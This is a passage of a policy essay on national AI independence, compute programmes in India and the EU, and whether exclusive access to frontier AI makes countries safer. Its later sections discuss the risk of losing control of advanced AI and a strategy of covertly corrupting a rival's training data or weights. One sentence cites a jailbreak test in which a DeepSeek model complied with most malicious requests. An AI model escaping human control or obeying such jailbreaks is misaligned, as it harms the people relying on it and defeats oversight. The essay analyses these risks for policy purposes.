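Some of this money has produced working models. In November the government presented EKA-1, which has 26 billion parameters and which its developer trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, and assuming that the model uses all its parameters for every token, training took

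6 × 26 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a little over 1 per cent of the 10²⁶ operations that the United States once used as its threshold for controlling model weights. EKA-1 can run on machines with no internet connection, which suits a defence ministry or a bank, but it isn't a substitute for a frontier model.

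The training run is small for reasons beyond the number of chips. If all 45,000 GPUs were H100s in a single cluster running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 65 days. But several providers supply the chips, the types probably vary, and hundreds of projects share them. A frontier developer also needs compute for experiments. India would have to stop supporting most of the 237 projects to give one laboratory a chance of training a frontier model.

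After the June order, Indian business leaders asked for far more money. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the software company Infosys, proposed a fund of ₹50,000 crore a year for AI and other advanced technology, nearly five times the Mission's whole budget. He also wanted ₹2 trillion in credit guarantees for data centres, hardware and chip factories, according to The Telegraph India's *AI curbs expose domestic gaps as India Inc seeks stronger sovereign strategy*. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that the government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled infrastructure. But the Mission's budget was still ₹10,372 crore in November.

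### Europe's shared computing sites

European governments are pooling money through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which already runs shared supercomputers. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running models. Eighteen EU countries, including France, Germany, Poland and Spain, agreed to jointly buy computing time from these centres.

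The governments would not own the sites. A consortium of companies would build one, and the EU and national governments would sign contracts to buy a guaranteed share of its computing time over, for example, five years. That guaranteed income should make it easier for the consortium to raise the rest of the money. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets these minimum sizes and maximum EU payments:

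| | Four medium sites | Three large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, H100-equivalents | 25,000 each | 40,000 each | 220,000 |
| First phase, EU money | €100 million each | €200 million each | €1 billion |
| After expansion, H100-equivalents | 75,000 each | 100,000 each | 600,000 |
| Second phase, EU money | up to €400 million each | up to €800 million each | up to €4 billion |

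National governments must at least match the EU's payments, which brings the public total to €10 billion. The Commission expects private investors to add €20 billion.

Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not yet agreed. The EU will pay no more than 17 per cent of a site's spending on computing equipment. A large site would therefore have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion, but EuroHPC JU puts the whole cost of a site at €4 billion to €5 billion or more. A consortium will probably receive less than €1 billion unless it builds well beyond the minimum.

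The deadline for bids, originally 12 November, has slipped repeatedly. EuroHPC JU moved it to 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay very regrettable but said that governments had asked for time to arrange their financing. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for large sites has since moved again, to 30 December. Successful bidders must open their sites within 18 months of signing a contract, so a site contracted in mid-2027 might open at the end of 2028.

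Demand may be a harder problem than the schedule. Early interest was strong, with 77 proposals for 60 locations. But by late November some likely participants doubted the business model, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays anonymous interviews by another outlet. They said that few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, and that about 70 per cent of demand is for running models. The likely participants are negotiating for public money, so they have a reason to sound reluctant. Still, their complaint is consistent with the fact that most businesses use models that someone else has trained.

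Europe has public AI computing in operation. The German supercomputer JUPITER, which has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, is one of the world's ten most powerful, and a second European machine of its class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The EU also plans 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers. Virkkunen said in November that some were running and others were under construction, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* (2026).

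Spreading 600,000 H100-equivalents across sites in at least seven countries makes it easier to win political support, but no government gets a machine with more than a fraction of that capacity. Customers also share the sites, so if France wanted to train a very large model, the operator would only have to provide an undivided block of chips on a "best-efforts" basis, after negotiating around other customers' work.

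### What independence costs

Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents of compute in December 2025. JUPITER has about 1.4 per cent of that, and India's whole pool has at most about 2.6 per cent if none of its chips is stronger than an H100. All seven gigafactories, fully expanded, would have about 600,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Epoch's estimate for SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American frontier developers.

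SpaceXAI will keep adding compute while Europe builds. If its compute doubles every nine months, in line with worldwide chip sales, it will grow 16-fold between December 2025 and December 2028, to 9.6 million. The first phase of all seven European sites combined would then have about 2 per cent as much compute as SpaceXAI.

EuroHPC JU's estimate of €4 billion to €5 billion for a site gives a rough price for catching up. OpenAI's compute of December 2025 equals 17.4 sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, so the cost would be

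17.4 × €4 billion to €5 billion ≈ €70 billion to €87 billion.

Newer chips would lower that figure, while electricity, staff and the next generation of hardware would raise it. The estimated cost is in line with Indian experts' view that closing their country's gap would take tens of billions of dollars. Europe's plan of about €30 billion would cover less than half of the estimated cost, even if all the private funding came through.

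Running models independently is much cheaper than training them at the frontier. A first-phase site with 25,000 H200s could hold about 3,100 copies of a one-terabyte open-weight model, each serving many users at once. One medium-sized site could therefore give a good deal of protection to a government that mainly wants its hospitals and tax offices to keep working after a cut-off, though the government would still need someone to publish a good model.

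### The foreign parts of a sovereign system

Politicians use "sovereign AI" for systems that a country controls itself, but these systems usually contain foreign parts.

| Layer | EU gigafactories | India's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly American at first; European designs encouraged later | Imported GPUs; two of the three new models trained on Google's chips |
| Operation | Under EU control, by qualified staff inside the EU | Approved providers supply the shared pool |
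| Cloud and system software | Foreign suppliers allowed at first; a European alternative due within four years of opening | Mostly foreign outside the programme |
| Models | Each customer chooses | Domestic models for some uses; frontier models foreign |

Chips are the hardest part to replace. The EU makes less than 10 per cent of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for advanced ones, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). The European Commission has proposed a second Chips Act to support chip design and manufacturing in Europe, but new factories take years to build.

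American rules still apply to American chips used abroad. The European tender requires a site to be immune from interference by foreign law, but if the site uses Nvidia chips, it will be subject to the American limit on compute for Chinese companies. Europe could easily accept this limit if it never planned to serve those companies. The more serious risk is that BIS might restrict spare parts, software updates or the next generation of chips, although existing machines would keep running for a while.

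The gigafactories' main customers can also include American cloud providers, the companies Europe is trying to depend on less. The services these providers sell from a site need not meet all of the sovereignty conditions. EuroHPC JU accepts this because large early customers make a site easier to finance. But if Microsoft rented half a site, many users would still depend on Microsoft, even though Europe had the building and the operator.

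Europe's position in AI models has also weakened. According to Business Standard, France's Mistral is the European front-runner but lost a lot of ground in the months before July 2026. More public compute could help Mistral if the company can get enough of it in one place.

### Adopting Chinese open models

Adopting a Chinese open-weight model gives a country a capable model without the cost of training one from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION and the UAE's K2 Think, for example, are both built on Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba had already paid for the initial training, which is the most expensive part, and the developers trained their own copies further and kept control of them.

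In India the idea gained support after the June order. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, urged Indian organisations to use smaller models, including Chinese ones, and asked, "why pay money to people who don't even want to sell to you?" He blamed the wrong party, since Anthropic wanted to sell and the government had stopped it. His advice is still practical for tasks such as sorting invoices or answering routine questions, which a model some months behind the frontier can do.

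It is hard to tell how many organisations outside China have followed such advice. OpenRouter's figures on open-weight models cover only the American users of one service. They also count tokens, so a few heavy users could account for much of the traffic. Download counts would be no better, because a model downloaded once may go unused or serve a million customers. Two projects, in Singapore and the Emirates, show that governments and national developers are willing to build on Chinese weights, but they don't establish a general shift.

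### Continuity terms in contracts

A customer that prefers an American model can at least ask its supplier to share the risk of losing access, but standard terms leave that risk with the customer. According to a review of the main AI vendors' contracts by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, described in Solicitors Journal (2026), many vendors can suspend the service when the law requires it, and some can change the list of countries they serve during the contract. They often treat a government order as force majeure, an event outside their control that excuses them from performing, while the customer usually still has to pay.

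Suppose a Danish insurer pays €300,000 a month for a model that then disappears for 19 days, as Fable 5 did for the public. Under terms like these, it could owe about €190,000 for a service it didn't receive. The journal suggests that customers ask for:

- proper notice and a duty on the provider to restore service quickly;
- a lower fee if only a weaker model is available;
- the right to leave without penalty if the model they signed up for is withdrawn;
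- a duty on the provider to find out whether it needs export permits and to obtain them.

Such clauses move money from one company to another but can't keep a model running, because no contract lets a provider disobey its own government. A notice requirement would also have helped little in June, when Anthropic itself had only hours' warning. According to the journal, vendors will negotiate when a deal is large or strategic enough, so a small Danish clinic would probably have to accept the standard terms. Lawyers have suggested these clauses, but that doesn't show that vendors have agreed to them. The journal's most useful advice is for customers to design their systems so that they can switch to another model.

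### The Cloud and AI Development Act

Governments are large enough customers to demand better terms, and the European Commission wants EU law to require some of those terms. It proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order. The Commission aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by limiting permit approval to 12 months in special zones. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) already includes, among the reasons for the law, the risk that a decision abroad could interrupt services in Europe.

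The most contested part sorts cloud providers that want public-sector customers into four levels. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026) explains the main requirements:

1. Almost every provider to the public sector must keep its infrastructure and customers' data in the EU.
2. The staff who run the service must also be in the EU. A foreign-owned provider must take measures to keep the service going and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls.
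3. The provider must be owned and controlled in the EU, or in a country that the Commission has approved.
4. Approval of a foreign country no longer helps, and the provider must keep effective control of all the software in its service.

An American company would struggle even at level 2. Microsoft could keep a Dutch water authority's data and the engineers in the Netherlands, but American export rules would still apply to its American-designed chips and software. It could prepare a European subsidiary to carry on alone, but whether that would satisfy an auditor depends on details EU lawmakers haven't settled. Level 3 would be harder, because the Commission can approve only countries that can't force cloud providers to degrade or interrupt their services. The June order makes it hard to argue that the United States qualifies, even though the order was directed at a model developer rather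 than a cloud provider.

Public buyers would also have to give credit for European technology and research, up to a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120. A European bidder could therefore beat a slightly better American one, but not one far ahead on price and quality.

European firms have generally viewed the proposal more favourably than foreign firms, some of which call it discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Euronews (2026) reports mixed reviews, including the criticism that the plan amounts to "intrusive market engineering". A hospital may get a worse or more expensive service if its government excludes the leading providers. But comparing services only on price and quality leaves out the harm a sudden cut-off would do across the health system, which a single hospital has little reason to insure against.

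The proposal is not yet law because the European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on a text. Two members of the Parliament presented a draft report in November, and one of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warned that "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Their version would make private companies in sectors such as energy and health assess whether their critical activities need level 2 or higher, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*.

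Even at level 3, the law would leave a gap, because it mainly concerns who owns and runs the cloud. A French provider could qualify while using Nvidia chips, and its customers could use an American model hosted elsewhere. If the US government cut off access to that model, applications built on it would stop working even if the French servers kept running.

### Signs of fragmentation

Fragmentation would divide countries into groups with separate suppliers, models and rules, and each group would pay for similar things. So far there is more evidence of governments preparing for this than of customers changing suppliers.

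European cloud spending has moved towards American companies over the longer term. EU providers' share of their home market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies hold more than 70 per cent. Most of the decline came long before the June order, so it isn't evidence of how customers reacted to the order. Given these shares, customers would have to move a lot of spending away from American providers to change the market.

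Some of the new spending will duplicate facilities that exist elsewhere. India is funding 12 model projects and Europe is planning seven large sites, although both could rent from American companies. Not all of the spending is waste, because EKA-1 supports more than 100 human and programming languages, and Europe needs more data centres whoever owns them. Even if the whole €30 billion gigafactory plan were duplication, it would equal about 11 per cent of the €264 billion the EU spends each year on proprietary American technology.

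Much of the €30 billion would also go to American chipmakers, since the chips will still come from the United States, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. In its first years, the European effort would therefore divide ownership of data centres more than supply of hardware. Chinese open models could divide the market further, but a country can run Qwen on Nvidia chips, as many developers do, without joining a Chinese bloc.

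### Dependable access or ownership

Many countries could gain more from dependable access to foreign models than from weaker models of their own. Yadav (2026) makes this case for India in *The fable lesson*. He argues that competing at the frontier would require computing power India doesn't have and a chip industry that would take many years to build. It would also divert money from turning other people's models into useful products for farmers, hospitals and small businesses, which India does well. He wants India to use its market as leverage, since it is the largest for AI users and developers outside the United States and China. He cites a survey in which 41 per cent of Indian workers used AI almost daily, compared with 19 per cent of Americans.

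Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, responded to the June order with a warning that became a Business Today headline, *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Both men gain when customers worry about access, because their companies sell alternatives to American models, but their central point is sound. The US government cut off Anthropic's Indian customers even though Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep them. India's large market gives it influence over companies, which may lobby on its behalf, but much less over officials who believe national security is at stake.

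The length of the interruption supports Yadav's argument. If an order like June's lasted 19 days every year, customers would still have the best models about 95 per cent of the time. During the June shutdown they could also use Anthropic's other models. Few businesses would accept a weaker model all year to avoid such an interruption. The argument is weaker for services that can't stop, and for a cut-off that comes during a crisis or never ends. Neehar Pathare, who runs the Indian security company 63SATS Cybertech, complained in June of a "dangerous asymmetry of defence", because attackers could keep working while Indian defenders lost the newest tools.

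India can set different policies for different users. A software exporter in Bengaluru can rent the best American model and switch suppliers if it loses access. The national payments system needs a model that runs on Indian machines and that its engineers have already tested, even if that model is Chinese and a year old. Keeping this fallback ready costs far less than trying to build a frontier model. It also improves India's bargaining position when it negotiates for access, because being cut off would do less damage.

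## Whether exclusivity makes its holders safer

Restricting access to frontier AI reduces customers' trust in the United States and pushes other countries to pay for substitutes. Advocates of exclusivity accept these drawbacks because they expect a lead in AI to make the countries that hold it safer. They argue that a lead would keep military and hacking abilities from rivals and give developers time to make their systems safe. The leading countries could also offer access to others in return for cooperation.

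### The entente and nonproliferation proposals

The best-known plan of this kind is the "entente" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build stronger models quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and take the same deal. Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes the plan, quotes its main passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

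In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued against selling China's government any chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He thinks China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the decisive period for AI will probably fall within those years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed that coalition members share chips freely, adopt compatible safety tests, defend one another against AI attacks and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards.

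The security case for exclusivity depends on how powerful AI becomes and how soon. Amodei expects systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thinks an army three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If AI instead spreads through the economy slowly, as electricity did, a rival a year behind loses much less, and excluding it is harder to justify.

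The second proposal, aimed mainly at terrorists, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and dangerous model weights like the instructions for a biological weapon. Sellers would need licences that recorded every buyer and resale. Inspectors would check that chips were still where their owners had declared them, and the chips could estimate their location from signal delays and shut down if someone moved them to the wrong country.

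Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights secured well enough to stop well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees. They do not try to keep weights from a superpower's spies, which they consider implausible, partly because Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and removing them would drive talent abroad. They also want China to keep track of its own chips, for the same reason that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.

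Limits on chips protect less well against terrorists than limits on uranium, because a small group can rent enough machines to run a published model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. The ban would need China's agreement, because Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

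The two plans may therefore conflict. Amodei wants to isolate Beijing until it accepts the coalition's terms, while the ban needs Beijing's help now. They could still be compatible if each government thought the ban made it safer. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but thinks biological weapons may be an exception, since even dictatorships don't want a large bioterrorist attack.

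### Racing and sabotage

Tegmark objects that if one side races for superiority, its rival will race too, and both will neglect safety. He believes that developers are closer to building AI that matches humans at essentially all cognitive tasks than they are to knowing how to control it. If so, both sides lose control no matter who finishes first. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" to distinguish it from an arms race, whose winner at least ends up better off than the loser.

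He proposes that each country allow any AI its makers can control, subject to safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft, and hold back anything more general until its developer can give a numerical guarantee of safety. He expects China to adopt such standards out of self-interest. That is plausible if its government shares his view of the danger, but not if it thinks it can control the system or fears its rival's victory more than an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this difficulty about voluntary pauses in general, arguing that armed forces want the abilities a pause would forbid and that no one can yet verify that the other side has stopped.

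Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from what each fears most, as a reader pointed out in reply to Tegmark. People who mainly fear losing control of AI want to slow the race, while those who mainly fear permanent authoritarian rule want democracies to win it. Evidence about chips or smuggling will not settle which fear is better founded.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article first published in the magazine Current Affairs, makes a related criticism, that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke it to arm. It argues that his emphasis on hostility towards China makes the arms race he fears more likely. China's draft export controls of October 2026 fit this pattern. But American controls did not start Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. Its main programmes to build a domestic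 chip industry began years earlier, according to *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China.

Sabotage is a more dangerous response than racing. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no superpower would let another gain a monopoly on AI far more capable than humans. The threatened country would first steal information about the project, then secretly corrupt the training data or weights, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and a saboteur could still get in through employees or networks.

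Data centres are fragile, as the reported Iranian drone strikes in the Emirates in March 2026 showed, but it is much less clear when a government would decide to attack one. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a training run for a superweapon might look like a training run for a coding assistant. A government could act too late if it waited for proof, or start a war over a commercial product if it acted on suspicion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it breaks an agreed limit, but no government can rely on such inspections yet.

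Amodei could reply that an open coalition is not a monopoly, but China might see little difference, because he also warns that the leader in powerful AI could make its lead permanent by using each generation of models to design the next. That possibility gives China as good a reason to stop democracies from taking the lead as it gives democracies to want it. So far, the known Chinese responses have been smuggling, distillation, support for domestic chips and new export rules, all much milder than sabotage.

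### Whether a lead buys safety

Anthropic argues that a close race makes AI more dangerous because companies release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It believes that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would also put them in a better position to discuss safety with China.

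Anthropic also cites evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test using a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer American leadership. However, Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and its evidence predates late 2026, when several of them reduced their models' hacking abilities.

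Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race. A number of teams, n, compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The other variables are:

- c, a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ;
- s, the team's level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety;
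- e, enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding to 1 if it thinks that as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, and staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

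s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. Any higher level would tempt the follower to take more risk and win.

To express this in months, suppose dropping every precaution would save a team a year. One unit of lead is then 12 months, so a four-month lead gives Δ = 1/3. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is (1/3) ÷ 0.5 = 2/3, so the chance of disaster is one in three.

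| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 67% | 83% |
| 4 months | 33% | 67% |
| 8 months | 0 | 33% |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how much time precautions take or how to measure hostility. But the pattern supports Anthropic's view that a long lead is safer than a short one. Evaluators have measured a lead of a few months, which leaves a large risk if the two sides are hostile.

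Exclusion can also raise enmity, and then the longer lead may not help. If chip controls lengthen the lead from four months to six but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety falls from 67 per cent to 56. In this model, controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

Having fewer competitors lowers the risk of disaster in most cases. If µ and enmity are both 1 and all teams know each other's capability, the average risk is 83 per cent with five teams and 67 per cent with two. Information about capability can raise the risk. The average for two teams is 50 per cent when neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. A follower that knows it is only slightly behind can see that cutting a few precautions would win the race, and the leader has to cut some too to stay ahead.

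That result seems to conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues' call for more openness between rivals. But their inspectors would report what a project was trying to build, not how capable its builders were.

Several of the model's assumptions favour the case for a lead. The leader's safety depends on how far it is ahead of the team in second place, and in AI that team is probably American. If OpenAI is a month behind, Anthropic gains little room for caution from being a year ahead of Moonshot. American companies may be less hostile to one another than two governments are, and Congress could require all of them to take the same precautions, such as the mandatory testing that Amodei wants. Without such a law, a national lead could simply let American companies race each other.

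In the model, the leader can also use its spare time only to make its AI safer. A company could instead use that time to win customers, and an army could use it to deploy weapons. Precautions in the model always work if a team takes enough of them, but Tegmark thinks nobody knows which precautions would work on the systems he fears. If he is right, the extra months help only if researchers use them to discover precautions that work. The model also leaves out theft, sabotage and distillation, any of which could shorten the lead.

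Armstrong and colleagues do not consider enmities above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than its rival's success. Governments may sometimes think that way. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of a test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

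### Allied defences and lost customers

The entente promises mutual defence, but an ally without access to the strongest model can't use it to check its own systems for weaknesses. Attacks that exploit those weaknesses can also harm the country that withheld the model. If criminals shut down the port of Rotterdam, for example, American exporters lose business too.

Supporters of brief exclusive access reply that early users, such as Glasswing's members, repair software that allies also run. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, with help from Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025.

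This reply is less convincing for power grids and water systems. Hendrycks and colleagues note that operators may leave flaws unrepaired for years because they can't stop the machinery, or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Attackers can also study a published repair to find the flaw, then look for systems that haven't been repaired. A lead of four to eight months is long enough to repair a browser but probably not to replace the control software in a Polish water plant. These operators need early access and people who can act on what the model finds.

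A second drawback is that excluded customers may buy from a competitor, giving it more money and feedback to improve its products. Amodei dismisses this argument when it is applied to selling chips to China, which he compares to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that an American company made the casings. He also rejects the idea that strong Chinese models prove export controls useless. When DeepSeek's releases caused alarm in early 2025, he told ChinaTalk that the releases made the controls more important, because China now had a company that could work near the frontier.

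Whether customers can switch to another supplier depends on what the government restricts. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will supply 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Few countries could replace American chips with Chinese ones on a large scale, since China doesn't have enough for itself. Replacing an American model is much easier because a customer can download a Chinese one within hours. The objection is therefore strong against restrictions like the June 2026 order and fairly weak, for now, against chip controls.

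Foreign sales also help pay for the American lead. Anthropic lists a lack of revenue and investment among the reasons Chinese laboratories trail. By the same reasoning, an American laboratory that lost its customers in Europe and India would have less money to train its next model.

### Power inside the leading countries

Exclusivity could protect a country from foreign governments while making its own government more dangerous. Governments have always needed many people to carry out repression, and some of those people refuse. A government with automated drones and surveillance would need far fewer people. Amodei ranks democracies that lead in AI second only to China's Communist Party among the powers that worry him, and his list also includes AI companies, among them his own.

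Amodei's remedies are mainly domestic laws. He would ban mass surveillance and propaganda aimed at a government's own people, and he would let a court or legal panel stop autonomous weapons that had received unlawful orders. He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. That proposal is hard to combine with strict exclusivity. If only the state and a few approved companies may use the best model, a small business that the state is suing can't use one as capable.

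The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that the necessary checks exist. The June order against Anthropic came in a single letter without explanation, months after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, belong to the existing alliance, Pax Silica, and Washington has approved large chip sales to the Emirates. Amodei warns that an undemocratic government could seize the data centres on its territory and use the AI running there, though he thinks this is less dangerous than a country being able to develop frontier models itself.

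Giving everyone the strongest models would not solve the problem, because terrorists would get them too. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments restrict abilities that help attackers more than defenders, such as designing pathogens, where a cure takes far longer than an attack. Abilities that mainly help defenders would spread widely. Most people would then have most of AI's uses, and governments would have much less exclusive power than if they restricted whole models. This approach would work best if developers could remove or block a dangerous ability without weakening the rest, which is easier with hosted models because users can't strip out their safeguards.

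### Britain and the McMahon Act

The United States has tried excluding allies from a powerful technology before. British scientists helped develop the first atomic bombs under a secret agreement that Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed in Quebec in 1943. Most members of Congress knew nothing of the agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country. While Congress was debating the bill, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, and the arrest made members less willing to trust even close allies.

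A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb without American help. Britain tested one in October 1952, a little over six years after the US Atomic Energy Act became law. It could probably have done so sooner with American designs, though nobody can say by how much.

The act did not cause a comparable delay for the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain, with the help of designs that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on in 1945. Fuchs had come to the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos as a member of the British team. His case supports Congress's fear that allies could leak secrets, but it also shows that a country gains little by restricting access after a spy has already passed those secrets on.

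Britain regained full cooperation in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik had alarmed the US government and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. By then Britain and the United States had spent 12 years duplicating each other's work. Congress amended the law to allow the sharing of weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress. Britain qualified, but France, which did not test a bomb until 1960, did not. An ally could therefore get American help by first building the weapons that the United States had hoped to keep to itself.

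The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 did not lead the Soviet Union to accept arms control. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under an international authority, and Moscow refused. The two countries signed their first treaties limiting strategic weapons in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. This counts against Anthropic's expectation that talks with China will go best from a position of large advantage, although Washington and Moscow had many other reasons to agree in 1972 and not in 1946.

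Sharing had its own failures. Amodei compares the entente's offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1950s programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. In that period Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. A coalition that shares chips in return for promises would face the same risk unless it could inspect the chips or cut off their use.

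The British case suggests how a capable ally will react when Washington cuts it off without warning, and Europe's plans for its own data centres are a mild version of the same reaction. But it is a poor guide to whether the ally will succeed, because AI models become outdated much faster than bombs did. Britain's 1952 bomb was still a deterrent in 1958, even though the United States had better ones, while a six-year-old AI model would be nearly useless against current systems. An ally that wants independence therefore has to keep spending to catch up. Few allies can afford this, which gives Washington more power over them than it had over Britain. However, they can also use AI models that developers publish for free, while Britain had no free, working bomb designs to use.

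### American export limits on encryption

Encryption is closer to AI in that ordinary companies wanted it and anyone could copy it. In the early 1990s the US government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to keep reading foreign messages. It generally let companies sell mass-market encryption programs abroad only if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. American customers could use 128-bit keys. The number of possible keys doubles with each bit, so a 128-bit key has

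2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

times as many possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger machines.

Foreign customers soon had better options. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies complained that the export limits cost them sales without keeping the technology from anyone. The Clinton administration relaxed the limits in stages, and in January 2000 it let companies sell products with keys of any length to most private customers abroad after a technical review.

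The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption abroad. For much of the 1990s, most people outside North America used browsers and office software with weak encryption, because they took whatever came with the product. Intelligence agencies presumably learned a good deal from this, but what they learned is secret, so outsiders can't compare it with the lost sales.

Many websites and browsers kept the old export-grade encryption for compatibility, and in 2015, 15 years after the rules changed, researchers showed that attackers could make them use it. Some of the vulnerable sites belonged to the US government. A weakness that Washington had required in products for foreigners was now endangering Americans. A government takes a similar risk when it keeps allies from repairing software its own citizens also use.

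The encryption precedent fits open-weight models well, since an American ban on publishing them would mostly send customers to foreign versions. But the best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones, whereas a foreign program with a 128-bit key protected messages as well as an American one did. Customers who switched to foreign encryption also had no reason to come back, because a good cipher stays good for decades, while those who switch to a weaker AI model have a reason to reconsider each time an American developer releases a better one.

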